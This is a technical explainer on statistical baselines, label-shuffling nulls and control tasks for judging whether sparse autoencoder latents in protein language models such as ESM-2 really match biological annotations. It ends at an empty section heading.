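# Baselines and controls for matching model features to biological annotations

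## What is matched against biological annotations, and how is the match scored?

Machine-learning models of proteins, genes and genomes turn each sequence into long lists of numbers. To find out what a model has learned, researchers often take one of those numbers at a time, record where it is high and where it is low, and compare the pattern with a database in which curators have marked known biological features, such as the places where a protein binds a metal ion. If the two patterns agree well, they report that this part of the model detects metal-binding sites. Baselines and controls show how much of the agreement would have appeared anyway, for instance with scrambled labels or an untrained model. Much of the work so far concerns proteins, and the basic vocabulary comes from there.

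### Proteins and protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, commonly a few hundred letters long. Each position in the string is called a residue. A signal peptide is a stretch of residues that directs the protein's transport in the cell. An active site is the handful of residues that take part in a chemical reaction. A domain is a longer piece, often a hundred residues or more, with its own fold. Related proteins tend to keep the same amino acids where a change would disrupt the protein's function, and biologists call the short recurring patterns motifs.

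A protein language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The one most studied here is Meta AI's ESM-2. Training hides a random 15% or so of the amino acids in a sequence and adjusts the network to predict them from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). Although the network never receives labels for what a protein does or how it folds, researchers can recover some of that information from its internal numbers, including which amino acids touch each other in the folded chain.

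ESM-2-8M, the smallest ESM-2 model, has six layers and about 8 million weights. It represents each residue as a vector of 320 numbers, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, or the residue's embedding, and each of its coordinates is an embedding dimension. Each layer contains a feedforward block, which computes a larger set of intermediate values, called neurons, before adding its result to the vector.

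Papers do not consistently distinguish neurons from embedding dimensions. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) uses "neurons" for the 320 coordinates of ESM-2's embedding. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) reports neurons and embedding dimensions in separate columns, and their scores differ.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small text model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour an explanation called superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activity patterns.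 These directions overlap, but the overlaps rarely cause confusion if only a few properties are present at any moment. If the same holds for proteins, ESM-2 could represent zinc fingers (small domains that hold a zinc ion) well even if none of its 320 coordinates tracked zinc fingers alone.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small second network that rewrites each embedding as a few active entries from a much larger dictionary. Simon and Zou follow the design of Bricken and colleagues. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the embedding of one residue. The encoder computes an activation for each dictionary entry $i$:

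$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding from whatever is active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that entry $i$ contributes. Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$, and the penalty drives most activations to zero. Biology appears nowhere in this objective. One dictionary entry, together with its activation on every residue, is a latent.

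Simon and Zou trained their SAEs on embeddings from 5 million protein sequences and expanded the 320 coordinates 32-fold, to 10,240 latents. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained SAEs on ESM-2's residual stream. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a larger SAE, with 16,384 latents, for ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion weights. This SAE enforces sparsity directly by keeping exactly 64 latents active on each residue.

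Geometrically, the encoder formula defines a latent as a direction in the embedding space with a cut-off below which the latent is inactive. An embedding dimension is a direction along one axis of that space. Latents, neurons and embedding dimensions all give one number per residue, so researchers can score any of them against the same labels. "Unit" is the general term for all three.

### The labels

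The usual source of labels is Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* dates Swiss-Prot to July 1986. An expert curator evaluates each entry, but the statements in it may rest on an experiment or a computational prediction. According to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*, each statement has a record of its source. Each category of annotation counts as one concept, and the concepts that Simon and Zou scored include active sites, disulfide bonds (links between sulfur atoms that stabilise a fold), helices, signal peptides, chemically modified residues and many individual domain types.

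Curation is slow, so a missing label does not establish that the property is absent. Curators of another database, for short motifs, had entered only about 350 motifs by 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Simon and Zou's *InterPLM* describes a latent that was active on a conserved residue of the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. Of the proteins that activated it strongly, only one lacked a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. A different database, InterPro, did list a Nudix motif for that protein, so the scoring had counted a probably correct hit as an error. Reviewers for the service PREreview asked whether BLAST, a standard search for similar sequences, would have found the missing label just as well.

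### The InterPLM recipe

Simon and Zou randomly sampled 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, each under 1,024 residues long, and split them evenly into validation and test sets. They converted the annotations into yes-or-no labels on residues, and kept a concept only if the validation set contained more than 10 separate domains or more than 1,500 residues labelled with the concept. They scored 433 concepts.

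Activations come in arbitrary units, so Simon and Zou then divided each latent's activations by its highest value in a scan of 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, which put every latent on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing these values with a yes-or-no label requires a threshold above which the latent counts as "on". They tried five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and kept the one that gave the best score for each pair of latent and concept.

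The score is a variant of F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the residues where the latent is on that carry the label:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false positives}}$$

Recall, in its ordinary form, is the share of the labelled residues on which the latent is on. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

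and it is high only when both are high.

Ordinary recall can make a good detector look worthless when a label covers a whole domain and the latent responds to one spot in it. Latent 7653, one of the cleanest detectors in Simon and Zou's fourth-layer SAE, is active at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In all 45 of these proteins in the test half, it was active at both positions and never outside the labelled domain, so its precision was 1.0. Its recall was only 0.011, because it marks two of the domain's roughly 180 residues, and its ordinary F1 was therefore 0.02.

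Simon and Zou therefore left precision as it was, counted per residue, and redefined recall per domain:

$$\text{recall}_{\text{domain}} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all domains}}$$

The recombinase latent activates in every domain, so its recall rises from 0.011 to 1.0, and its F1 of 0.02 becomes a domain-adjusted F1 of 1.0.

The adjustment is sensible for a case like this one, but it makes high recall easy to reach for long domains. A unit that activated at random on 1% of residues would activate at least once in about 84% of domains 182 residues long. The score then has to rely almost entirely on precision to distinguish real matches from chance ones.

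Simon and Zou used the score in two ways. For each concept, they picked the latent with the highest F1 on the validation half and reported that latent's F1 on the test half. They also collected all latent-concept pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on the validation half, rescored them on the test half, and counted those that stayed above 0.5. The second procedure gave their main result of up to 2,548 matched latents in one layer, about a quarter of the dictionary, compared with at most 46 embedding dimensions.

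Two features of the procedure affect how to read such counts. First, the labels also helped to choose the SAE. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings, scored them on a fifth of the validation half against the 135 concepts common enough to use there, and kept the SAE whose best latents had the highest average F1. Second, closely related proteins can land in both halves of the data, because Simon and Zou don't describe grouping proteins by sequence similarity before splitting them. In *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for judging genetic variants, Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) describe the gold standard as forming such groups first and then putting each whole group on one side of the split. Without this grouping, a latent that responds to a single protein family can pass the second test because the same family appears in both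 halves.

The pass mark of 0.5 is also lower than the word "detector" suggests. A unit that touches every domain clears 0.5 with a precision just above one third, so nearly two thirds of the residues where it is on can lie outside the concept. Simon and Zou describe three latents that all count as matches for the TonB-dependent receptor, a barrel-shaped protein in the outer membrane of bacteria. One scored 0.998 and was specific to that receptor. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 and responded to barrel-shaped proteins more widely. With full recall, a score of 0.611 corresponds to a precision of 0.44.

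### Scores without a threshold, and scores for genes

Other studies avoid thresholds by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a unit ranks a random labelled residue above a random unlabelled one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance for a unit picked without looking at the labels. Among SAE latents in the 650-million-weight ESM-2, *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* gives 0.966 for chloroplast transit peptides, which route a protein to the compartment where plants carry out photosynthesis, and 0.535 for turns in the protein chain. The AUC does not depend on how common a concept is, which makes concepts easier to compare, but a unit with a high AUC for a rare concept can still be wrong most of the times it is active.

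In models of gene expression, each activation corresponds to a gene instead of a residue, so researchers take the genes on which a unit is most active and count how many belong to a known set, such as a metabolic pathway. An enrichment test then gives the probability that the same number of genes, drawn at random from a background list, would overlap the set at least as much. If that probability is small, researchers count the unit as matching the set.

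### Why a score needs a comparison

Bulloni and colleagues quote older results on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer network such as ESM-2 weighs other positions in the sequence when it updates one of them. In those results, up to 51% of attention went to binding sites, roughly ten times the background rate of 4.8%. The 51% would mean little without that background rate. An F1 of 0.6 is reported without one, and the right rate varies by concept.

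A unit that is on at every residue touches every domain, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share $p$ of residues that carry the label. Its F1 is therefore $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.02 for a concept that covers 1% of residues, but 0.5, the InterPLM pass mark, for one that covers a third of them, even though the unit carries no information about biology. A latent that is faintly active at nearly every residue comes close to this case when the activation threshold is 0, because any activation above 0 then counts as on.

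The search is also much larger for latents than for embedding dimensions. With 433 concepts and five thresholds, one layer's 10,240 latents give about 22 million chances to find a good agreement, while the 320 embedding dimensions give about 690,000. Testing on the held-out half removes matches that arose by chance from particular validation proteins, but not matches that recur for uninteresting reasons, such as those from the always-on unit.

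Even when a high score isn't due to chance, it may not support the researchers' claims about the SAE or about what the language model learned. Four controls each address a different alternative explanation for the score.

| Rival explanation for a high score | Control | How it works | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and selection: a search this large turns up good matches by luck | Shuffled labels | Reassign the annotations at random under stated constraints, leave the activations alone, and repeat the whole search | The units agree with these labels better than the same search would with unrelated ones |
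| No need for a dictionary: the model's own units match the concept as well | Neurons and embedding dimensions | Score them on the same proteins by the same rules | The SAE isolates concepts that single units of the model do not |
| No need for training: the input sequence and the network's architecture are enough | Random-weight model | Use the same architecture with untrained, resampled or shuffled weights, and train a new SAE on its embeddings | The language model learned something about the concept |
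| No need for learned directions: any large set of sparse directions contains a good match | Random dictionary | Keep the trained language model, but fix the directions of the SAE at random values | SAE training found directions that a random draw would miss |

Simon and Zou ran two of these, the embedding dimensions and a model with shuffled weights.

Controls are not interchangeable, as the phosphotyrosine label shows. Phosphotyrosine is the amino acid tyrosine with a phosphate group attached, so every residue with that label is a tyrosine. Tyrosine makes up about 3% of residues in proteins generally, so if the unlabelled residues come from whole proteins, a unit that is active on all tyrosines has an AUC of about 0.985, even with no information about phosphate. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* reports an AUC of 0.991 for this concept in ESM-2-8M,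 for both SAE latents and neurons, which is only slightly higher. Shuffling the labels freely over all residues lowers the tyrosine unit's AUC to about 0.5, which makes the original score look like evidence that the unit detects phosphotyrosine. Shuffling the labels only among tyrosines leaves the AUC unchanged, which shows that the score comes from detecting tyrosine. A random-weight model may also reveal this, because amino acid identity enters the network with the input and can survive in the embedding without any training.

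## How high can a score be when the labels are shuffled?

Shuffling the labels shows what scores a search finds when the labels are unrelated to the activations. For the simplest kind of unit, a short calculation gives these scores without shuffling.

### The score of a random unit

Suppose that a unit is on at a random fraction $q$ of residues, whatever those residues are. A concept covers a fraction $p$ of all residues, in domains that are each $L$ residues long. Since the unit's activity is unrelated to the labels, a share $p$ of its active residues carries the label on average, and this share is its precision. The unit misses a domain only if it is off at all $L$ residues, which has probability $(1-q)^L$. Its expected domain-adjusted score is therefore roughly

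$$F_1=\frac{2p\,r}{p+r}\le\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad\text{where } r=1-(1-q)^L \text{ is the recall.}$$

The upper limit corresponds to a recall of 1, and it equals the F1 of a unit that is on everywhere.

The domain adjustment raises the chance-level F1 a lot for common concepts but hardly at all for rare ones. Suppose a unit is on at a random 5% of residues, and a concept covers 1% of all residues, in domains 100 residues long. The unit's domain-adjusted recall is 0.994, but its precision is only 0.01, so its F1 is about 0.02. With the ordinary recall of 0.05, its F1 would be 0.017. If the concept instead covers 30% of all residues, in domains of the same length, the same unit has an ordinary F1 of 0.09 and a domain-adjusted F1 of 0.46.

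These figures are averages, and a large search can find units that score far above average by chance. The rarest domain concepts that Simon and Zou kept have just over 10 domains in the validation half. Such a concept might have 11 domains of 100 residues each among 25,000 proteins of about 300 residues, or 7.5 million residues in total. To get an F1 above 0.5, a unit must be active in at least four of the 11 domains with very few false positives. The easiest way to do this at random is to be active at exactly four residues, each in a different domain. The probability of this is below $(1{,}100/7{,}500{,}000)^4$, or about $5\times10^{-16}$. Even if all 22 million combinations in the search were units of this kind, the chance that any would succeed is less than one in 100 million.

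Neighbouring residues resemble each other, as do related proteins, which makes high scores far easier to get by chance. If residues were independent, luck would explain practically none of the matches for rare domains.

### A high score that locates nothing

Consider a family of related proteins, each 300 residues long, in which a labelled domain covers 200 residues. A unit is on at every residue of every member of the family and off everywhere else. Its precision is 200/300, its recall is 1, and its F1 is

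$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1}{\tfrac{2}{3}+1}=0.8.$$

The score of 0.8 is well above the InterPLM pass mark of 0.5, yet the unit has the same value inside and outside the domain. If a curator moved the label to any other 200 residues of the same proteins, the score would still be 0.8. The domain adjustment doesn't cause the high score, since ordinary recall is also 1.

Real labels come close to this case. Simon and Zou list two regions, "Pyrophosphorylase" and "N-acetyltransferase", among the concepts matched by latents. In Swiss-Prot, these names mark the two halves of GlmU, a bacterial enzyme that carries out two reactions. A unit that was on throughout GlmU and nowhere else would have a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67 against each label. It would count as a match for both halves without distinguishing between them. The latents that Simon and Zou found may well be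 more specific, but an F1 above 0.5 doesn't establish that.

The AUC has the same problem if the unlabelled residues come from the whole database. The whole-family unit then ranks nearly every labelled residue above nearly every unlabelled one, so its AUC is close to 1. If the unlabelled residues come only from the proteins that carry the label, as in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, its AUC falls to 0.5.

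The unit does respond to the family, and a trained model may have had to learn something to make that possible. But the score of 0.8 doesn't support the claim that the unit detects the domain.

### The best of many candidates

If each of the 22 million combinations in the search over latents had a one in 100,000 chance of passing by luck, about 220 would pass. At the same rate, about 7 of the 0.7 million combinations for embedding dimensions would pass.

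Family-wide units make the difference larger in practice. Suppose proteins fall into 5,000 families, and each unit is on throughout every protein in one randomly chosen family. Take a concept that occurs in a single family and covers two thirds of each protein in it. The probability that a dictionary of 10,240 such units contains one with an F1 of 0.8 for this concept is $1-(1-1/5000)^{10240}$, or 87%. For a set of 320 units, the probability is 6%. The larger dictionary would appear to detect far more domains, even though no unit in either set locates a domain within a protein.

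The best score also depends on how independent the labelled residues are, not only on the number of units. Suppose a concept has 100 labelled residues and each unit has a different graded value at every residue. If the residues are independent, the best AUC with random labels is typically about 0.61 among 10,240 units and 0.58 among 320. If the 100 residues instead form five blocks, and each unit has nearly the same value throughout a block, there are only five independent observations, and the typical best AUC rises to 0.92 for 10,240 units and 0.84 for 320.

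SAE latents behave differently because they are zero almost everywhere. If each of the 10,240 units is on at only 1% of residues, the best one will typically be on in two of the five blocks, which gives an AUC of about 0.70. That is lower than the 0.84 for the 320 graded units, even though the search covers 32 times as many units. The chance level therefore depends on how many units there are, how often they are on and how their activity clumps along the sequence. A formula covering all three would be hard to write, so researchers are better off measuring the chance level on the activations they have.

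### What a held-out half corrects

Scoring the chosen unit again on a held-out half removes most of the advantage of a large search. If a pair has a one in 100,000 chance of passing by luck in each half, and the halves are independent, the expected number of pairs that pass both is 22 million divided by 10 billion, or about 0.002. Simon and Zou's test on both halves is therefore a strong safeguard against lucky passes. They don't specify whether they kept the threshold from the validation half or chose it again on the test half. Choosing it again would bring back a small part of the selection effect.

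The safeguard fails when related proteins appear in both halves. If the GlmU sequences are split evenly between the halves, a unit that is active throughout GlmU gets the same score on both.

The usual remedy is to keep relatives on the same side of the split. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) did this for DNA in *SeqMaestro*, when they predicted how fast a chemical mark returns to segments of mouse chromosomes after DNA replication. Their 5,789 segments came from 1,362 longer stretches, and they kept all segments of a stretch together. A protein concept that occurs in only one family needs a different kind of control, because all its examples land on one side of the split, leaving nothing to test on the other.

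### A null for the maximum score

A permutation null can include the search itself. For one concept, the procedure is:

1. Record the highest F1 over all units and thresholds with the real labels. Call it $M_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels, leave the activations alone, and repeat the whole search. Record the new highest score.
3. Do this $B$ times to obtain $M_1,\dots,M_B$.
4. Compute the p-value

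$$P=\frac{1+\#\{b: M_b\ge M_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Each shuffled search tests as many units as the real one, so luck in picking the best unit inflates both scores by the same amount. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of electrical brain recordings, also gives its null the same selection advantage as the observed score. A larger dictionary has to beat a higher shuffled score, so this null is suitable for comparing 10,240 latents with 320 embedding dimensions. Researchers can also equalise the number of candidates, for example by searching only 320 latents drawn at random.

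The added 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is one more random labelling, and its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the $B+1$. It comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$, so no p-value can be smaller than that. With a hundred permutations, the p-value can't fall below 0.0099, however extreme the real score is. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), which presents a method for finding links between time series, adds the 1 for the same reason and cites a 2010 paper by Phipson and Smyth, whose title states that permutation p-values should never be zero.

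This limit matters when there are many tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 22 million tests at a level of 0.05, researchers would need about 443 million permutations before any result could pass. Using a null of the maximum for each concept reduces the number of tests to 433, so about 8,700 permutations are enough.

If the null used a single maximum over all concepts, the most common concept would dominate it. For example, if a label covers a third of all residues, a unit that is always on has an F1 of 0.5 in every shuffle. A score of 0.4 for a rare domain would then look unremarkable, even though the chance level for that domain is 0.02.

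In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used a null of the maximum for a text model. They compared each SAE latent's average activation on answers to introspective questions with its average on answers to practical ones. They divided the answers at random 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference over all latents. With 200 random divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

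Their null was easier to beat than it looks. For two of their three models, the data had 100 answers to each of 40 prompts, and random division put answers to the same prompt in both groups. Keeping all answers to a prompt in the same group would have been stricter, and would have widened the null roughly tenfold if those answers had been identical. A protein study that split members of the same family across groups would have too narrow a null for the same reason.

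### Ways to shuffle

A shuffle destroys some properties of the labels and keeps others. If it destroys a property unrelated to the claim, a unit can beat the null because of that property alone.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | A unit that can beat it without locating the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Single residues, across all proteins | The total number of labelled residues | One that is on throughout a protein family |
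| Single residues, within each protein | The number of labelled residues in each protein | One that is on near the start of every protein, scored against signal peptides |
| Circular shift within each protein | That number, and the length and spacing of labelled blocks | The same start-of-protein unit |
| Whole annotations, moved to unrelated proteins of similar length | The length of each block and its distance from the start | One that is on throughout a protein family |
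| Labels exchanged among residues of the same amino acid within each protein | The amino acids that carry the label, and their number in each protein | One that is on at conserved residues in general, scored against active sites |

Shuffling residues one by one breaks up blocks of labels, which can make the null much too easy to beat. For example, a protein might have 300 residues, with a labelled domain of 30, and a unit might be active on a single run of 30 residues, 15 of them inside the domain. If the 30 labels are scattered at random, the probability of an overlap of 15 or more is less than one in ten million. If the labels stay together and the block is placed at random, the probability is about one in ten. The observed overlap is the same in both cases, so most of the apparent evidence against the first null comes from the unit and the label both occurring in runs.

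For domain-adjusted F1, the 30 labeled residues must still count as one domain for recall after shuffling scatters them. The run of 30 active residues then includes at least one of them 96% of the time, compared with 20% when the labels stay in one block. Shuffling single residues therefore raises the null's average recall but makes an unusually large overlap much rarer.

A circular shift slides all the labels in a protein along by the same number of residues, and labels that run off the end reappear at the start. This keeps the blocks of labels intact. *The Platonic Brain* uses circular shifts for brain recordings because a rotated series keeps the same values in the same order and loses only its alignment with the other series. A free shuffle would also destroy the order.

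*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes two weaknesses of shifting. Small shifts leave a slowly changing signal almost unchanged, and short recordings allow too few shifts that differ enough from one another. Proteins are short by this standard. In a 300-residue protein, a 30-residue block has only ten non-overlapping positions, and a 200-residue domain overlaps its original position by at least 100 residues after any shift. One protein therefore provides little evidence, and researchers have to shift many unrelated proteins independently and pool the results.

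The method also assumes that every position is equivalent. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* points out that a circular-shift test is valid only if shifting leaves the distribution under the null unchanged. Signal peptides are at the start of a protein, so shifting them into the middle produces labels that never occur in nature, and a unit that merely responds to the first 20 residues will easily score above the null.

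Moving complete annotations from one protein to another solves the problem of position, because a label near the start stays near the start. But if each protein receives its new labels independently, related proteins no longer share labels. The whole-family unit from earlier then scores nearly zero in every shuffle, so its real score of 0.8 looks highly significant. A stricter shuffle moves the labels of an entire family to another family of similar size. In a dictionary of 10,240 units, each active throughout one of 5,000 families, at least one unit would then reach 0.8 in 87% of shuffles, and the real 0.8 would no longer stand out.

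**Matched bins.** Many labels occur on only one or two amino acids. Phosphotyrosine labels, for example, occur only on tyrosines, so shuffling them among tyrosines doesn't change the score of a tyrosine detector. Researchers can control for any other property that might explain a match by exchanging labels only between residues that are similar in that property.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text models. It tests whether a word's category, such as "animal", can be identified from the weights a model uses to predict that word. Common and rare words have different weights, and some categories contain more common words than others. He, Shen and colleagues therefore shuffled the category labels within groups of words with similar frequency, length and other properties. They also trained a classifier on those properties alone and tested random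 sets of words matched to each category. For a protein concept with 200 labelled cysteines, a matched set would be 200 other cysteines, preferably from the same proteins.

Matching goes too far if researchers match on the property that defines the concept, because nothing remains to detect. In a bin of residues with the same amino acid, neighbours and position in the fold, labelled and unlabelled sites would hardly differ.

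### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another kind of comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal vectors. A probe may be accurate because the model represents parts of speech, or because the vectors identify each word and the probe has memorised which words are nouns.

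To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label every time the word appeared. "Dog" might always belong to category 7. No grammatical rule explains these labels, so a probe can do well only by identifying individual words and memorising their categories. They called this a control task, and they defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

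Probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech differed widely in selectivity. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but considerably less selective.

Unlike an ordinary shuffle, a control task assigns its arbitrary labels consistently. A control for protein annotations should do the same, since members of a family usually carry the same label in the same place. Matching single units involves no classifier that could memorise the labels, but searching 51,200 combinations of latent and threshold for every concept gives a similar freedom to fit arbitrary ones.

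In a biological version, researchers could group proteins into families by sequence similarity and align the members of each family. For each real concept, they would pick the same number of families of similar size that lack the concept. In each of these families, they would mark a block as long as the real domain, at a random place but at the same aligned position in every member. They would then run the complete search on this invented concept, choosing the unit on one half of the data and testing it on the other, and repeat it with new random blocks. Selectivity would be the F1 for the real concept minus the average F1 for the invented ones.

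A dictionary of family-wide units would have a selectivity of about zero, because its units score as well on an arbitrary block as on a real domain of the same length. Some of the most impressive latents could also score well on arbitrary blocks. For example, Simon and Zou's recombinase latent would keep its domain-adjusted F1 of 1.0 on any block that included the two positions where it activates. Its score is good evidence that it picks out a particular site in recombinases, but depends very little on where the annotated domain starts and ends. Computing recall per residue would make the score sensitive to these boundaries, but would also penalise the latent for being precise.

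### Label permutations in published studies

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee ran a large-scale label permutation in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*. They trained SAEs on three layers of ESM-2-8M and tested whether information such as database annotations, the local shape of the protein chain and position in the sequence could predict where each latent is on. To limit the influence of large families, they grouped Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity and sampled at most one protein from each group.

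For the null, they shuffled each latent's active residues within each protein, which keeps the number of active residues but breaks up the runs. They did this 100 times per latent and method, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. By this test, 87% to 95% of latents in a layer were significantly associated with at least one kind of information.

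That coverage consists mostly of weak predictions. For the predictions from local shape, Setlur and colleagues measured strength with the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about 0.01. Among the latents that passed, between 82% and 95% scored below 0.3 on held-out proteins, and only 2% to 6% scored above 0.6. They note that significance measures departure from the null, not predictive strength, and they concentrate on latents above 0.3.

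Rules based only on position, such as "the first 20 residues" or "the last tenth of the protein", passed for 62% to 79% of latents. Some latents may really respond to position, but the null probably raised this share because it didn't preserve runs of neighbouring residues. A latent that is on in such a run will match some stretch of the protein more closely than scattered residues do. A circular shift would have kept the runs and better tested how many of these associations remain.

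With 100 shuffles per latent, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so when 10,240 latents are tested, no latent can pass the correction unless at least 2,028 pass together. In layer 4, 93% of latents passed for local shape. At that rate the p-value cut-off is about 0.046, so a latent can pass even if three of its 100 shuffles scored as high as the real data.

For local shape, Setlur and colleagues also checked whether model fitting had inflated the real scores. Their main test kept each trained classifier fixed and shuffled only the active residues. In layer 4, they retrained the classifiers after every shuffle, so that fitting noise could raise the shuffled scores as well. The number of significant latents fell by only about 0.3%.

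Setlur and colleagues also tested whether a database label predicts which proteins activate a latent, regardless of where in the protein it activates. For this test's null, they shuffled the latents' peak activations among the sampled proteins, and the median F1 was about 0.5. It was probably this high because they drew up to 50 proteins from each of 11 levels of activation, which made active proteins much more common in the sample than in Swiss-Prot as a whole, and because they kept the best of many thresholds. This F1 counts proteins, so it isn't the same quantity as InterPLM's, but a score of 0.5 on this test would be no better than the typical shuffled score.

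Simon and Zou did not shuffle the concept labels. They did permute activations, but to test whether a latent's active residues lie close together, not whether the latent matches a Swiss-Prot concept. For up to 100 proteins per latent, they compared the average activation around the peak with the average of five random permutations, both along the sequence and within 6 ångströms in the folded protein. They also ran the same kind of search, with the real labels, on a model with shuffled weights, which gives some indication of what a large search finds by chance. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* describes cross-validation and a held-out half in its main text, but no label permutation.

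Other studies use similar scores but differ in how much selection they involve. *ProtSAE* (2025), which trains SAEs on protein models with the help of labels, tries eight thresholds for each concept and keeps the best. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares latents with binding sites on human chromosome 14 at a single fixed threshold of 0.15, which avoids the inflation that comes from choosing the best threshold. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts the Swiss-Prot concepts for which at least one latent has an F1 above 0.5. The natural baseline for this count is the same count with shuffled labels.

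The searches are also getting larger. *RumiFold* (2026), a language model that predicts protein structures, has SAEs with 16,384 latents, and its evaluation covers 562 residue-level and 8,714 protein-level concepts. That makes about 152 million latent-concept pairs, compared with 4.4 million in InterPLM, before counting thresholds. For gene expression models, the usual null is a random set of genes instead of a shuffled sequence. Against that null, 52.4% of the active latents in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched at least one known gene set.

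## How large is the reported advantage over neurons and raw embedding dimensions?

Simon and Zou counted 2,548 matches between SAE latents and Swiss-Prot concepts in the best layer of ESM-2-8M, compared with at most 46 in any layer for the model's own units. The SAE matches covered 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the model's units. Simon and Zou called this gap strong evidence that protein language models store information in superposition.

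The SAE figure fell slightly when the work appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025. Bulloni and colleagues, who cite that version, give 2,309 features against 46, again with 143 concepts, which lowers the ratio from 55 to 50. In the abstract of their revised preprint, Simon and Zou replace the counts with words and add that ESM-2 with 650 million weights captures "substantially more" concepts than the 8-million-weight model. That result compares two language models, so it doesn't show whether the gap between latents and embedding dimensions persists at the larger size.

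According to InterPLM's *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, the larger model's SAEs have 10,240 latents for 1,280 embedding dimensions, or 8 per dimension, compared with 32 in the small model. If the number of units is the main cause of the gap, the gap should be much smaller in the larger model, so measuring it there would be informative.

### What the "neurons" are

The 46 matches come from the 320 embedding dimensions, which Simon and Zou call neurons. They rescaled each dimension so that its lowest value in their Swiss-Prot sample became 0 and its highest became 1. To score the dimensions with the same code as the SAE features, they passed the rescaled values through an SAE with 320 latents whose encoder and decoder were both the identity matrix, so the values came out unchanged.

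Much of the comparison is even because the tests of features and baselines used the same proteins, concepts, score and held-out half. PREreview's reviewers counted the neuron comparison among the study's validations.

Simon and Zou prepared the SAE latents and the embedding dimensions less evenly. For each layer, they chose the SAE whose latents best matched the concepts from 20 candidates, while the embedding dimensions had only one version. The larger differences are in what the headline number counts and in the thresholds.

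### What 2,548 counts

The figure caption gives 2,548 as the number of features, but the procedure in the methods section counts latent-concept pairs, so a latent that matches both "zinc finger" and "RING-type zinc finger" would count twice.

Simon and Zou also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the latents across layers. That is fewer than 2,048 of 10,240, so 2,548 can't be a number of latents. It is probably a number of pairs, which would be consistent with the 20% limit.

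The 143 concepts probably come from all six layers combined, whereas the 2,548 pairs come from one layer. An appendix lists the concepts matched by a latent in any layer, and it has about 140 entries. Asterisks mark the 14 concepts that an embedding dimension also matched, one fewer than the 15 in the main text. The missing concept may be one that a dimension matched but no latent did, which would exclude it from a list of SAE matches.

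Thirteen of the 14 are domains, including protein kinases and ABC transporters, and the other is the label for disordered regions, which lack a fixed fold. No embedding dimension passed for an active site, a short motif, a signal peptide or a zinc finger.

### The gap per unit and per concept

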